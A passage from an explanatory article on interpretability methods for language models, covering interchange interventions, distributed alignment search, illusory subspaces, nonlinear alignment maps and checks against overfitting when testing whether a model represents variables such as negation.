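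To find out, Geiger and colleagues performed *interchange interventions*. Suppose the model is processing a negated pair with "trees" in the first sentence and "elms" in the second, where the entailment holds. The researchers replace one hidden state with the corresponding state from a pair with "pugs" and "dogs", where the first word is more specific. If that state holds the variable, the later layers should apply "not" to the new value, and the model should answer that the entailment no longer holds. This is close to a test for a reusable operator, because the same "not" has to act on an operand from a different sentence.

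The researchers tried 36 locations on a sample of examples and chose the most promising one, which was in layer 3. They ran all roughly 7 million possible swaps there, then searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. They calculated that if swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

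This rules out independent coin flips as an explanation, but real swaps are not independent, since a state that works in one example is likely to work in similar ones. The largest group contains under 4% of the examples and only 13 of the 69 more specific words. Together, the four groups account for at most 0.24% of the swaps (original derivation). Many other swaps may also have worked, because a single failure excludes an example from a group. So the title's claim that the model *partially* embeds such a theory is fair. Geiger and colleagues note that larger groups may exist, partly because swapping an entire state may be too coarse.

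Geiger later worked with others on a finer method, *distributed alignment search*, which learns which part of a state to swap. Write h(x) for the state in the current run and h(x′) for the state in another run. The method replaces h(x) with

h(x) + UUᵀ(h(x′) − h(x))

where the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1. This copies the second state's position along those directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. The analyst trains U so that the swaps change the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

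Yoon and colleagues used the method to separate the type of answer from the choice of answer. Within a type, swapping four learned dimensions moved the Gemma models' preferences 30–39% of the way towards the other prompt's answer, while swapping random four-dimensional subspaces moved them by at most 0.2%. Random subspaces are a weak control because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only about 0.1% of the squared length of the difference between two states, so swapping it changes almost nothing (original derivation). The comparison shows that the learned dimensions matter, but it does not show how well the same training would have done for a variable that the model does not represent.

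### Illusory subspaces

A successful swap may not reveal how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that a swap can change the output as expected by activating a *dormant pathway*, one that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

A state with two numbers illustrates the problem (original example). The first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but changing it would affect later layers. The model's answer comes from another token, which contributes 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones. The final score is this contribution plus the second number.

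We now replace the part of the true statement's state along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the same part of the false statement's state. The true statement's state is (1, 0) and the false one's is (−1, 0), so the difference is (−2, 0). Its part along the diagonal is (−1, −1), and adding that to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The final score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the model now answers "false". The swap combined a number that the model ignores with one that never normally varies, even though it appears to have changed the model's representation of truth. Alignment search could find this direction because its training rewards any change that produces the predicted output.

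*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this critique. One difficulty is that a genuine representation can also include a part that the model ignores. If the two states were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the same diagonal swap would change the second number from 1 to −1, exactly as in an ordinary run. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by swapping each number separately. Neither swap has any effect in the illusory case, but in the genuine one, swapping the second number alone produces the effect (original derivation). Makelov and colleagues accept that swapping subspaces can be a valid method if researchers have additional evidence that the subspace is faithful to the model.

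### Aligning any network with any algorithm

The problem becomes much worse if the analyst may use nonlinear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for the task it solves by choosing a suitable map. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different states, and that at every layer some state leads to each possible output.

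The reasoning resembles Andreas's argument about lookup tables. If every input has its own state, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the state and look up the values of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the map can look up the output that the algorithm requires and return a state that makes the network produce it. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, its success is not evidence about the network.

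Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on swaps in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It also worked on small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

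One response is to allow only linear maps. As one language model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do.

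Using linear maps reduces the danger but does not remove it. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable the analyst is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone carried less risk than a more flexible class of linear maps, but they failed on tasks that needed the extra flexibility.

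Another response is to test generalization more strictly. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map no longer worked well. They describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The map had passed their ordinary test set, which also contained new examples, so new examples alone were not a strict enough test. Testing a fitted operator on a random split of statements has the same weakness.

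### Overfitting in interventions

Interventions therefore have the same problem that control tasks were meant to solve for probes. *CausalGym* (2024) adapts control tasks to interventions so that more flexible methods do not gain an unfair advantage. Besides training weights, analysts can also fit their conclusions to the data by choosing a layer or a group of examples after seeing the results. The checks in the table are original proposals.

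| What the analyst selects or trains | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The layer from which to restrict late attention | Choose it on some questions and report accuracy on others |
| Group of examples | The 98 sentence pairs on which every swap worked | Describe the group by its words, then test new sentences with those words |
| Subspace | The four dimensions for the choice of answer | Train another subspace in the same way with randomly reassigned answers |
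| Nonlinear map | The alignment for the order of names | Use new names, and repeat the search on a network with random weights |

A "not" fitted by least squares is trained to predict hidden states rather than to produce a particular answer, so the fitting does not search for a dormant pathway that changes the output. If, on statements and topics left out of the fitting, N h(A) makes the model answer as it would for "not A", that is stronger evidence than the same success from a subspace trained on the model's answers. The targets are also states the model produces on its own, so an accurate map is less likely to put the model in a state that never normally occurs (original derivation).

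Yoon and colleagues' average shift has the same advantage, since they computed it from hidden states alone. But subtracting the shift removes a negation that the model has already processed. Adding it to the hidden state for an affirmative question would test whether the shift can create a negation, and the model would have to find an alternative answer without any request for one in the prompt (original proposal).
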